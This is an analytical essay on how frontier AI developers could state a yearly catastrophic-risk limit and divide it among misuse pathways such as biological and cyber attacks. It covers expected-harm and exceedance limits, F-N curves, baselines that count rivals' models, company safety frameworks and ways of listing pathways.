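# Dividing a catastrophic-risk limit among misuse pathways in frontier AI safety cases

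## Risk limits, misuse pathways and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have relied on safety cases for decades. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) have started to use them too, and much of their argument concerns misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon or attack the computers that run a water supply. A developer can also state a risk limit, the most risk it will let the model add to the world. This limit can cover all kinds of misuse, but developers gather evidence about one kind at a time. To connect this evidence to the limit, a developer has to divide the limit among the routes to harm and show that the shares together stay within the total.

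### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components of a safety case: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The paper sketches a case for a model of that time. The objective is to keep the annual chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account, with an AI assistant that flags suspected violations of the usage policy to staff. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, and the evidence includes capability tests, reports from outside testers and a forecast of how much the model will improve within a year through better tools and prompting. Once the model's capabilities exceed that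 forecast, the developer has to write a new case.

The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. Developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to follow design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that following rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases emerged in response. Some critics say that safety cases can themselves give false assurance, because adequate ones are so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think that they do.

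A misuse pathway is a sequence of steps by which a kind of actor uses the system to cause a kind of harm to a kind of target. For example, a small terrorist group might steal a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), plan a biological weapon with the model's help, build the weapon and release it in a city. A criminal gang that used the same model through an ordinary paid account to extort hospitals would be following a different pathway. Safeguards are measures that make a pathway harder to complete. They include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests; classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers; identity checks; and account bans.

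Added risk is the risk with the system deployed minus the risk without it. People attacked hospitals' computers before language models existed, and a developer is responsible only for the difference its system makes. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend measuring that difference in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The risk without the system is hard to define, because the baseline could be a world with no AI systems or one that already has every other developer's systems. If each company also includes the models it expects its competitors to release, each can justify acting recklessly on the ground that the others will.

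### Limits on risk, on capability and on compute

A risk limit is easy to confuse with two other kinds of threshold. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, used the name "risk thresholds" for levels of model ability. Koessler and colleagues distinguish the terms by what each threshold measures.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation spent on training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), which gives its developer extra duties. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a known pathogen. A risk limit states how likely a harm of a given severity is allowed to be. Other industries already have such limits. US aviation rules allow a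 failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

People care about risk, but nobody can yet measure it well for AI. Compute is easy to measure but a poor predictor of harm. Capability falls between the two on both counts. The harm a given capability leads to depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, whether they can get access to the model and how well society has prepared, so the same capability threshold can correspond to a small risk in one year and a large one in another.

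Koessler and colleagues give several arguments for risk limits, of which consistency is the most relevant to dividing one. With a risk limit, a developer can count deaths from biological attacks and cyberattacks in the same unit and hold both to the same standard. With capability thresholds, a company may set its biological threshold at a much lower level of risk than its cyber threshold without noticing. Koessler and colleagues add, fairly, that good risk estimates would reveal this even without a limit. Fixing a limit in advance also prevents a company from seeing an estimate first and then deciding that it is acceptable. The company has to act on the result and focus on harm to society rather than proxies for it, but its engineers can choose whichever safeguards reduce the risk.

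The main objection to a catastrophic-risk limit is that the risk estimates are poor. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst events are inherently rare, and some routes to harm will not have occurred to anyone. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A second objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has countless consequences for which its maker is not responsible, so somebody must first decide which harms count. Choosing an acceptable level of risk also means putting a value on lives and deciding how cautious to be under deep uncertainty, though companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model.

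Assessors will also feel pressure to estimate low if their estimate decides whether a product ships, and the evidence is thin enough to let them do so. One remedy Koessler and colleagues propose is to break a risk into steps and have different assessors estimate each step, so that no single assessor controls the answer. This helps, but it also creates more estimates, and a small bias in each can add up to a large one in the total.

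They conclude that, for now, companies should use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, but should rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. That seems right for a go/no-go rule, but companies still need to explain how their capability thresholds relate to any amount of risk. The published frameworks show how far they have got with that.

### The companies' thresholds in late 2026

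A safety framework is a developer's general policy for assessing and reducing severe risks, whereas a safety case concerns one system. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the April 17 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are both recent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. For OpenAI's cyber levels, the table below follows the text that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

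| | Biological and chemical | Cyber | How the company describes unacceptable harm or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two thresholds: significant help for people with basic technical training in making or obtaining and using weapons of catastrophic potential; replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | No threshold | In words; no probability |
| Google | A critical level: help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale"; a lower, "tracked" level for significant but not severe harm (both also cover radiological and nuclear threats) | One critical level: help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | In words; a list of considerations decides what is acceptable |
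| OpenAI | A tracked category of capability | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Critical: finds and builds working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Severe harm has a size in deaths and dollars; no probability |

None of the three companies states a numerical limit on added risk in these rules, so none has a limit to divide. Google's wording comes closest because it refers to expected harm, which is probability times harm, summed over the possible outcomes, and could in principle be capped. But "severe scale" is not a number, and when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it weighs the strength of the safeguards, the breadth of the release, past incidents, and what other companies' models already allow. Considering other companies' models shifts the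 baseline, because Google defines its capability levels by harm relative to a world without generative AI.

The wording also makes the companies hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google's cyber level depends on an outcome and OpenAI's levels on what the model can do, so one model could meet OpenAI's definition of High without reaching Google's level. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in preparation. This is serious news about what the model may be able to do, but nobody could use it to estimate how much harm to expect in a year or how much of any overall limit the model would use up.

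Anthropic's policy poses a different difficulty because it has no cyber threshold. An earlier version named destructive cyberattacks as a concern but left the threshold open, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anthropic now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that analyses the risk remaining from each threat after safeguards and assesses the overall risk. A divided limit needs both assessments, but the policy has no rule for combining the individual risks into the overall one. The list of threats that every report must cover also excludes cyberattack, so the overall assessment could omit a major pathway unless Anthropic chooses to add it.

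Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one by the end of 2025. The team, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more checked every score for consistency.

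Overall scores ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which means saying how much risk it will accept. Meta had 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were under 10%. The companies did better where the scorers accepted a description in words. Meta earned 75% on that criterion for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each domain. No company combined severity with probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but neither said what probability of such harm it would tolerate. No company documented how it would choose a tolerance.

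The scores have limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They read only the frameworks, so a company with a careful numerical risk limit that it kept internal would still score badly. They checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good, and their benchmark is an aspiration borrowed from much older industries. SaferAI had also helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten. The rewrite would probably not have raised its risk tolerance score much, since the July 2026 version still doesn't include a probability.

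### What the law asks for

Legislators have set numerical thresholds for the size of a catastrophe. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Anterola and colleagues define catastrophic risk under both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as a risk of materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. They note that under SB 53 the property damage must come from a single incident. A thousand small frauds that together cost more than $1 billion in a year would therefore not meet the SB 53 threshold, even if they counted heavily toward a limit on yearly harm.

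These figures set how severe an event must be before the law treats it as catastrophic, but a risk limit also needs a maximum acceptable probability, which the figures do not provide. The companies also do not have to use the statutory meaning throughout. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document. A safety case written to Anthropic's own policy could therefore cover events of very different severity from one written to the California statute.

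European law distinguishes individual risks from overall risk more clearly, though for a different class of system. Article 9(5) of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which are defined largely by their use, such as in hiring or medical devices. As Koessler and colleagues quote it, the provider must judge both the remaining risk "associated with each hazard" and the "overall residual risk" to be acceptable, so clearing each hazard individually is not enough. The quoted wording gives neither a numerical limit nor a method for combining the hazards.

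Under the Act, measures for general-purpose models with systemic risk should be proportionate and take account of the severity and probability of the risks. Developers can show compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management.

### One claim about all misuse, many pieces of evidence

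Suppose a developer wants to claim, at the top of its safety case, that misuse of its model adds no more than an acceptable amount of risk. Its biology team has tested whether amateurs get further in planning a weapon with the model than without it. Its cyber team has measured how far the model gets through a simulated company network. Other staff have counted how often outside testers got past the model's refusals, and a security team has tried to steal the weights. These results are useful, but they are in different units and none of them covers misuse as a whole.

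Rocket launches offer a simple example of dividing a risk limit among hazards. US regulators used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. As Koessler and colleagues observe, this left the overall level about the same, since the separate limits added up to 90 in a million. The arithmetic worked because the list of hazards was short and there was a number for each. A limit for a single hazard has to be stricter than a limit for the total. If a developer checks ten misuse pathways against a limit meant for the total and finds each just inside it, the model may add nearly ten times the permitted risk.

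Frontier AI has no such short list of pathways. Its pathways also share safeguards, so a single jailbreak that works on every topic can raise the risk on several of them at once, and anyone who steals the weights can remove the model's refusals entirely. A developer can combine separate findings that biological risk and cyber risk are acceptable into a finding about misuse as a whole only after stating, in a common unit, how much risk each may contribute and how much is set aside for untested pathways.

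## Stating the overall limit so that it can be divided

A hypothetical developer has one frontier system and a limit of 10 added expected deaths a year from misuse. The number is chosen for easy arithmetic, not as a recommendation. Two analysts could apply this limit to the same system and get very different answers, because the developer hasn't decided where deaths must occur to count, what baseline to compare them with, or whether a second model would have its own limit of 10.

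### What the number counts

Deaths are a good unit for comparing pathways, since biologists and security analysts can both estimate them. But most cyberattacks cost money and kill nobody, so a large wave of fraud would use up none of a limit stated in deaths. The developer can convert damage into deaths at a fixed rate, but the result depends heavily on the rate. At $10 million per death, a cyber pathway that adds $50 million of expected damage a year takes up 5 of the 10 deaths. At $2 million per death, it takes up 25 and breaks the limit by itself. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) allows for separate thresholds, in dollars for cyber risks and in casualties for biological ones. This avoids putting a price on lives, but it leaves the developer with two limits that it can't add together.

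Some harms fit neither unit. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, regard damage to fundamental rights as inherently hard to quantify. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that nobody has settled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. A developer that states its limit in deaths needs separate rules for such harms.

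The period a limit covers matters as much as its unit. US aviation rules limit catastrophic failures per flight-hour, which Campos and colleagues convert to one failure per 114,155 plane-years. With 10,000 aircraft always in the air, that limit would allow about one such failure every 11 years, and doubling the fleet would double the number allowed. A limit per conversation would likewise let total harm grow as the model was used more. Under a yearly limit, the risk per user has to fall as the number of users rises.

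A yearly limit also needs a rule for delayed harm. Suppose the risk of someone stealing the weights this year adds one expected death in each of the next five years. The developer can count one death against each of those years' limits or all five against this year's. I am wary of using the first method for a release decision, because nobody can recall stolen weights.

The number also depends on the area the limit covers. A national regulator may care mainly about people in its own country, but users anywhere can attack targets anywhere. If the harm fell evenly on the world's population, a worldwide limit of 10 deaths a year would allow about 0.4 in the United States. A limit of 10 for each country would allow nearly 2,000 worldwide.

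The developer must also choose whether the limit applies to total risk or added risk. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattack, rather than creating a new one. If ransomware already killed 100 hospital patients a year, a limit of 10 total deaths a year would be exceeded before the developer released anything. Using added risk requires estimating the risk both with and without AI, and one of those cases is hypothetical. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to do this. Modellers first use historical rates, incident reports and expert review to estimate each step of a scenario in which nobody uses language models, and then estimate the risk again with the models included.

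*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes this approach to scenarios such as a gang breaking into a small company through its public-facing software and extorting it. The added risk there is the increase in risk when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI, whoever built it. A developer that compared this figure with its own limit would also be counting the risk from its rivals' models.

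The developer also has to decide which causes count. A limit on misuse leaves out accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, so accidents need their own limit or a share of this one. The developer must also decide whether to subtract the lives that the system saves. If attackers use it to kill 12 people a year and hospitals use it to block attacks that would have killed 5, the gross figure of 12 is over the limit and the net figure of 7 is under it. Caputo and colleagues want regulators and companies to consider benefits eventually, but would concentrate on harm until people can measure both well enough to compare them. Gross harm is also the better figure to divide, because it prevents a benefit on one pathway from hiding a harm on another.

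Finally, the limit can cover one model, one developer or the whole industry. With a limit of 10 deaths a year per model, a developer with five models could add 50. It could also raise its allowance by splitting one product into two, which would not work under a limit per developer. An industry-wide limit comes closest to what the public cares about, but no developer can show on its own that the industry meets it.

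### Which limits can be divided

Expected harm is the easiest quantity to divide. Let H<sub>1</sub>, H<sub>2</sub> and so on be the added deaths on each pathway in a year, and let E stand for the expected value. Then

E[H<sub>1</sub> + H<sub>2</sub> + … + H<sub>n</sub>] = E[H<sub>1</sub>] + E[H<sub>2</sub>] + … + E[H<sub>n</sub>],

because an expected value is a sum of outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and the order of adding makes no difference. The pathways need not be independent. If one jailbreak opens the biological and cyber pathways on the same day, the deaths will cluster, but their average stays the same. So if the shares add up to 10 and every pathway stays within its share, the total stays within 10.

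The developer must count each death on only one pathway. Each estimate must also include the days when safeguards fail. If the biology team assumes that the classifiers always work, its estimate is too low.

Exceedance limits cap the yearly probability of an event at or above a stated size, and they follow a weaker rule. Let A<sub>i</sub> mean that pathway i produces at least one such event during the year. Then

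P(A<sub>1</sub> or A<sub>2</sub> or … or A<sub>n</sub>) ≤ P(A<sub>1</sub>) + P(A<sub>2</sub>) + … + P(A<sub>n</sub>),

because the left side counts every possible outcome once at most, while the right side counts it once for each pathway that produces an event. Mathematicians call this the union bound. If ten pathways each have a 1-in-10-million chance, the chance of any event is at most 1 in a million. It could be as low as 1 in 10 million if the ten events always happened together. A developer that divides an exceedance limit this way is therefore always safe, though it may be stricter with itself than it needs to be. For rare, independent events the difference is tiny.

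The bound applies to single events. Two attacks that kill 600 people each add up to 1,200 deaths, though neither reaches 1,000. A developer that wants to cap the chance of 1,000 deaths over the whole year has to lower the death threshold for each pathway as well as the probability. With two pathways, the total can reach 1,000 only if at least one of them reaches 500, so the chance of 1,000 total deaths is at most the sum of the two pathways' chances of reaching 500.

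Capability thresholds can't be added together. If a model is just below a biological threshold and just below a cyber threshold, the developer can't combine the two results into one score or work out from them whether the total risk is 1 death a year or 1,000. The developer can, however, derive a threshold from a pathway's share of the limit. Campos and colleagues describe a relation between the tolerated risk, the capability that triggers action and the strength of the safeguards, in which a risk model and any two of these determine the third. Once the developer has given a pathway its share, it can work out how good the safeguards must be at each level of capability.

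For harms that are hard to measure, Campos and colleagues suggest describing the outcome in words and limiting its probability. Their example is a 10% yearly cap on the chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The union bound works for limits like this, so a developer can cap the chance that any of several scenarios happens. It can't say how many deaths they add up to. (A steady 10% a year also comes to about 65% over a decade, so the period needs attention here too.)

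### Two systems with 10 expected deaths a year

Suppose attackers use one system to kill ten people a year in ten separate attacks. A second system causes no deaths in almost every year, but has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a million. Multiplying that chance by the million deaths gives 10 expected deaths a year, so both systems are exactly at the limit.

Few people would regard them as equally safe. A million deaths at once would overwhelm hospitals and governments and probably cause many more deaths that the estimate leaves out. The second figure is also much harder to check. The first developer can roughly compare its estimate with a year of actual deaths. If the second developer's estimate is right, there is a 99.9% chance of seeing no attack in a century, but that chance would be nearly as high if the estimate were ten times too low.

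An exceedance limit distinguishes the two systems. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues sets one, requiring the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths to stay below one in ten million. The first system meets that limit easily and the second exceeds it a hundredfold. But an exceedance limit is a poor substitute for a limit on expected harm. A system that enabled one attack a month, each killing 900 people, would cause 10,800 deaths a year without any event reaching the 1,000-death threshold. A developer therefore needs a limit on expected harm to control the total, as well as an exceedance limit to control the large disasters that an average can hide.

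Engineers in the chemical industry and elsewhere combine the two ideas in a frequency-severity curve, usually called an F-N curve. For every number of deaths N, the curve gives F(N), the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. For the ten-attack system, F(1) is 10 and F(2) is zero. For the other system, F(N) is 1 in 100,000 for every N up to a million and zero above that. A regulator draws a limit line on the chart, and a plant passes if its whole curve lies below the line. The line therefore sets a separate exceedance limit for every size of event.

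The slope of the line shows how much more the regulator worries about large accidents. If the line falls as 1/N, an event with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. Dutch guidance for hazardous plants uses 1/N<sup>2</sup>, so such an event must be a hundred times rarer. Its limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths and 1 in 10 million a year for a hundred or more. The argument for the steeper line is that large disasters do damage beyond the deaths they cause. But the steeper line also treats a death in a large disaster as worse than a death in a small one, so it can lead a developer to focus its effort where it saves fewer lives.

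The curve also gives the expected deaths per year, which are the sum of F(1), F(2), F(3) and so on, because an event that kills k people appears in exactly the first k terms. For the second system, the sum is 1 in 100,000 added a million times, or 10 expected deaths per year. A limit line therefore puts some cap on expected deaths, though not always a useful one. If the line is c/N<sup>2</sup>, the sum never exceeds about 1.6c. If it is c/N, the sum grows with the size of the largest event on the chart, and reaches about 23c for an event that could kill everyone on Earth. This is a good reason to state the expected-harm limit separately. Dividing the line among pathways is simple, since their frequencies at each N add up to the total.

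Legal triggers for single incidents, like SB 53's for property damage, cause related confusion because they apply to the size of one incident, while a yearly limit applies to expected total harm. Suppose a law calls an incident catastrophic if it kills more than 50 people, and a developer sets a limit of 10 expected deaths a year. Although 10 is less than 50, the limit can still allow a risk of incidents that the law calls catastrophic. For example, a system with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 people adds only 0.06 expected deaths, which is far below the limit. Conversely, many small frauds can together exceed a yearly limit on losses without any of them meeting the trigger. If legislators added a maximum yearly probability to the trigger, it would become an exceedance limit, which developers could check and divide alongside the yearly sum.

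### One limit and many developers

Most discussion of AI risk management concerns what a single company should do. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all the companies together, and that it is hard to tell how much each system contributes or how systems might interact. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. If each adopted a limit of 10 deaths a year and used all of it, the total would be 130 a year.

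Radiation protection has dealt with this problem for decades. The current system of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice underlies radiation law in most countries, is set out in Publication 103 (2007). It says that a member of the public should receive a total of no more than 1 millisievert a year (a measure of dose weighted for its effect on the body) from all regulated sources, excluding medical treatment. Each source, such as a power station or a waste store, also has a lower ceiling called a dose constraint. For waste disposal, the commission recommends no more than about 0.3 millisieverts a year. Setting the constraint below the overall limit leaves room for other sources, and operators still have to reduce doses below the constraint as far as they reasonably can.

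An AI regulator could copy this structure with one limit for the industry and a lower constraint for each developer. An equal split of 10 deaths among thirteen developers gives each about 0.8, but every new entrant would shrink everyone else's share. A fixed constraint of 2 deaths each would be more predictable, but it would keep the total within 10 only with five or fewer developers. Shares proportional to use would reflect how many people each system reaches, but they would also reward companies that are already large.

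The comparison is imperfect because a radiation limit protects an individual, and few people live close to several large sources, so constraints of 0.3 rarely add up to more than 1 for anyone. A limit on expected deaths worldwide covers the combined harm from every developer, so the number of developers matters much more. Radiation regulators can also license each source and measure doses with instruments, but nobody can measure expected deaths from AI misuse that way.

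Somebody also has to choose the industry's limit. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for US aircraft, and Caputo and colleagues also think it should be decided by governments and public deliberation. Until then, Campos and colleagues want each developer to state its own tolerance openly and consult the public about it. That would be an improvement, but it would produce thirteen public limits rather than one for the whole industry.

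### Rivals' risk as the baseline

Added-risk limits have another weakness when there are many developers, because each can count its rivals' models in its baseline. If two developers release equally helpful models and both do this, neither model counts as adding any risk, even if together they have made attacks far more common.

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations refer to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly, when they discuss added risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI says it would announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's score for risk tolerance partly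 because version 3.0 of its framework lets the company justify deployment by comparison with competitors.

The companies' position has some merit. Safeguards cost money and hinder legitimate users, and they may achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But Williams and colleagues note that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers. A company that relies on the companies' argument also has to know how capable the rival's model is, how good its safeguards are and how much the total risk would change. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of these reliably. They add that some risks grow with the number of users, and that attackers may do more harm with two models than with either alone.

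The baseline can also drift. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that cumulative risk could grow exponentially. That is true if each release is allowed to raise the existing risk by some percentage. If each release is allowed to add 10 deaths a year, the growth is linear, but twenty releases still add 200 deaths a year.

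Added risk is also called *marginal risk*, and the LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the idea as an excuse for building dangerous systems. One argument in the discussion is that with only three to ten frontier developers, each should account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk, which is not negligible. A reply gives the example of three developers with an independent 80% risk each. If the risk is of a single irreversible catastrophe, the chance is 96% with two developers and 99.2% with three, so the third adds only about a thirtieth of the total. At the probabilities a safety case should be dealing with, the overlap between developers' risks is tiny. If each has a risk of 1 in 1,000, the third developer adds almost exactly a third of the total.

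Overlap between the models themselves is a bigger problem. Suppose misuse of two developers' models adds 10 expected deaths a year in total. The table shows what each developer would report.

| | Baseline includes the rival's model | Baseline has no frontier AI | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can use either model | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 10 |
| Attackers need both models | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 10 |

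Neither baseline gives figures that add up to the right total. When rival models are close substitutes, as leading models often are, leaving them out of the baseline errs on the side of caution, but it misses attacks that need both the developer's model and a rival's. Developers can fix both errors by using the baseline without frontier AI and assigning each attack to the model the attackers use, with an agreed split when they use more than one. The developers' figures then add up to the industry's total. A developer's figure also rises if it relaxes its safeguards and attracts attackers from a rival, even if the total stays the same.

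The rival's model still matters for estimating how much good a company would do by holding back a release. But dividing society's limit requires knowing how much of it the release would use up, so the invented developer should measure its 10 deaths against a world in which no one has built frontier AI. This baseline will become harder to estimate as the records of attacks before AI grow older, but it won't rise each time a competitor releases a dangerous model.

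## Listing the pathways and estimating the risk on each

The invented developer now has a limit of 10 added expected deaths a year and a baseline to measure it against. Before it can divide the limit among pathways, it has to list them and estimate the added risk on each. The list matters at least as much as the estimates, because a developer can correct a bad estimate when new evidence arrives but won't look for evidence about a pathway it hasn't thought of.

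### Actor, target and method

One way to list the pathways is to combine every kind of actor, target and attack method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does this for cyberattacks with five levels of attacker, seven types of attack and 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, which give 560 combinations. Many of these are implausible, such as a hobbyist breaking into a well-guarded military network, and the rest are too numerous to study one by one.

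A team led by Malcolm Murray of SaferAI wrote both that paper and its companion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The companion narrows the combinations to nine scenarios. The team favoured attacks with a track record and dropped any that seemed unrealistic, would gain little from AI, or closely resembled another on the list. The nine are invoice fraud by amateurs, extortion using stolen data, password theft for resale, attacks that flood a service with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage by the most capable states.

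This is a sensible way to choose case studies, but a risk limit also has to cover the combinations that the team discarded. An omitted pathway has no share of the limit, so it can push the total over the limit while every listed pathway stays within its share. For example, a developer might allow $100 million of added cyber damage a year and have listed pathways that add up to $90 million. If attacks on farm machinery, which nobody thought to list, add another $40 million, the true total is $130 million.

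Murray's team acknowledge that their selection leans towards familiar crimes, so it would miss an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of computer worm. They think new methods like this make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is plausible for everyday cybercrime but much less reassuring for catastrophes, where one new method could matter more than all the old ones. They also had to narrow many scenarios to estimate them accurately, and they say that covering much more of the total risk would take many more models.

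A developer can make its list complete by adding an "everything else" entry wherever it divides a category. It could divide misuse into biological, chemical, cyber and everything else, then divide cyber misuse the same way, into ransomware, espionage and so on. The developer then has to estimate the risk from each "everything else" entry. Engineers who model causes often include a small probability, called a leak term, for causes they have left out. Murray's team set theirs to zero for simplicity, but said they did not claim to have found every path. A developer that copied the zero into a safety case would be claiming that unlisted pathways add no risk. It would do better to estimate that risk, or to cover it with the part of the limit it keeps in reserve.

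Comparing two independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many pathways both have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 pathways, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's pathways. If it also found 60% of all pathways, the total is 50. The two lists together cover 46, so four are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate of four is probably too low, because teams that have read the same reports tend to miss the same pathways. It also doesn't measure harm, and a missing pathway could be more harmful than any on the lists.

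### Counting each harm once

Longer lists create the opposite problem. One of the nine cyber scenarios concerns access brokers, criminals who trick employees into installing password-stealing software and then sell the passwords. At the time of the sale, the company has lost little more than the cost of cleaning its computers. Much of the damage comes later, when a buyer uses the passwords to break in and encrypt the company's files for ransom. Murray's team included this later damage in the broker scenario because brokers would otherwise look nearly harmless.

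Now suppose the broker pathway includes $1 million of expected clean-up costs and $10 million of expected ransomware damage, and a separate ransomware pathway includes $30 million of expected damage, counting the same $10 million. Adding the two pathways gives $41 million, but the expected loss is only $31 million. The nine scenarios avoid this overlap only because both ransomware scenarios begin with a flaw in a public-facing web application rather than a bought password. A complete list must cover every ransomware attack, so a developer that widens its ransomware pathway to do this would again count some damage twice.

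The developer can avoid double counting by choosing one step at which to count harm. Counting at the last step puts $30 million on the ransomware pathway and $1 million on the broker pathway, while counting at the first step where the AI model helped puts $20 million and $11 million on them. Both rules give the right total, but they can lead to different decisions. Under the last-step rule, the people working on password theft would see only $1 million at stake and might decide that their safeguards hardly matter. Murray's team suggest chaining the risk models, so that the broker model's output feeds into the ransomware model. A developer could then count the damage once and still see how much of it began with a stolen password.

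Double counting within a single pathway makes the risk look too small instead. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the modeller multiplies the steps' probabilities. If antivirus software stops half of all attacks and the modeller counts it under both "running malicious code" and "evading defences", the estimated chance of getting past it falls from 50% to 25%. To avoid this, the team sometimes set the evasion step's success probability to 100% when the other steps already accounted for the defences.

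### Describing the actors

Of the three parts of a pathway, companies are vaguest about the actor. Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' safety frameworks for *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project submitted to Tsinghua University. Magic gave an unusually specific description of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft referred to "low-skilled" and "medium-skilled" actors, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe the actors. If two companies test their models with "novices" and get different results, an outsider can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or the novices.

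The cyber scenarios use a scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1 to OC5. An OC1 attacker is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and an OC3 attack is comparable to the work of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. Using this scale is convenient but requires assuming that skill, staff, money and time rise together. Zhang separates them into six attributes with 29 tiers in total.

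| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts a model through an existing interface; runs its own copy; builds tools around models; alters a model's weights; advances the field |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful field | None; knows the concepts; some specific expertise; works and solves problems independently; mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster; group with an informal leader; defined roles; central command; institution that keeps its knowledge when members leave |
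| Infrastructure | Public resources; restricted or institutional access; own purpose-built facilities; large, sustained facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
| Time | Under 24 hours; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; more |

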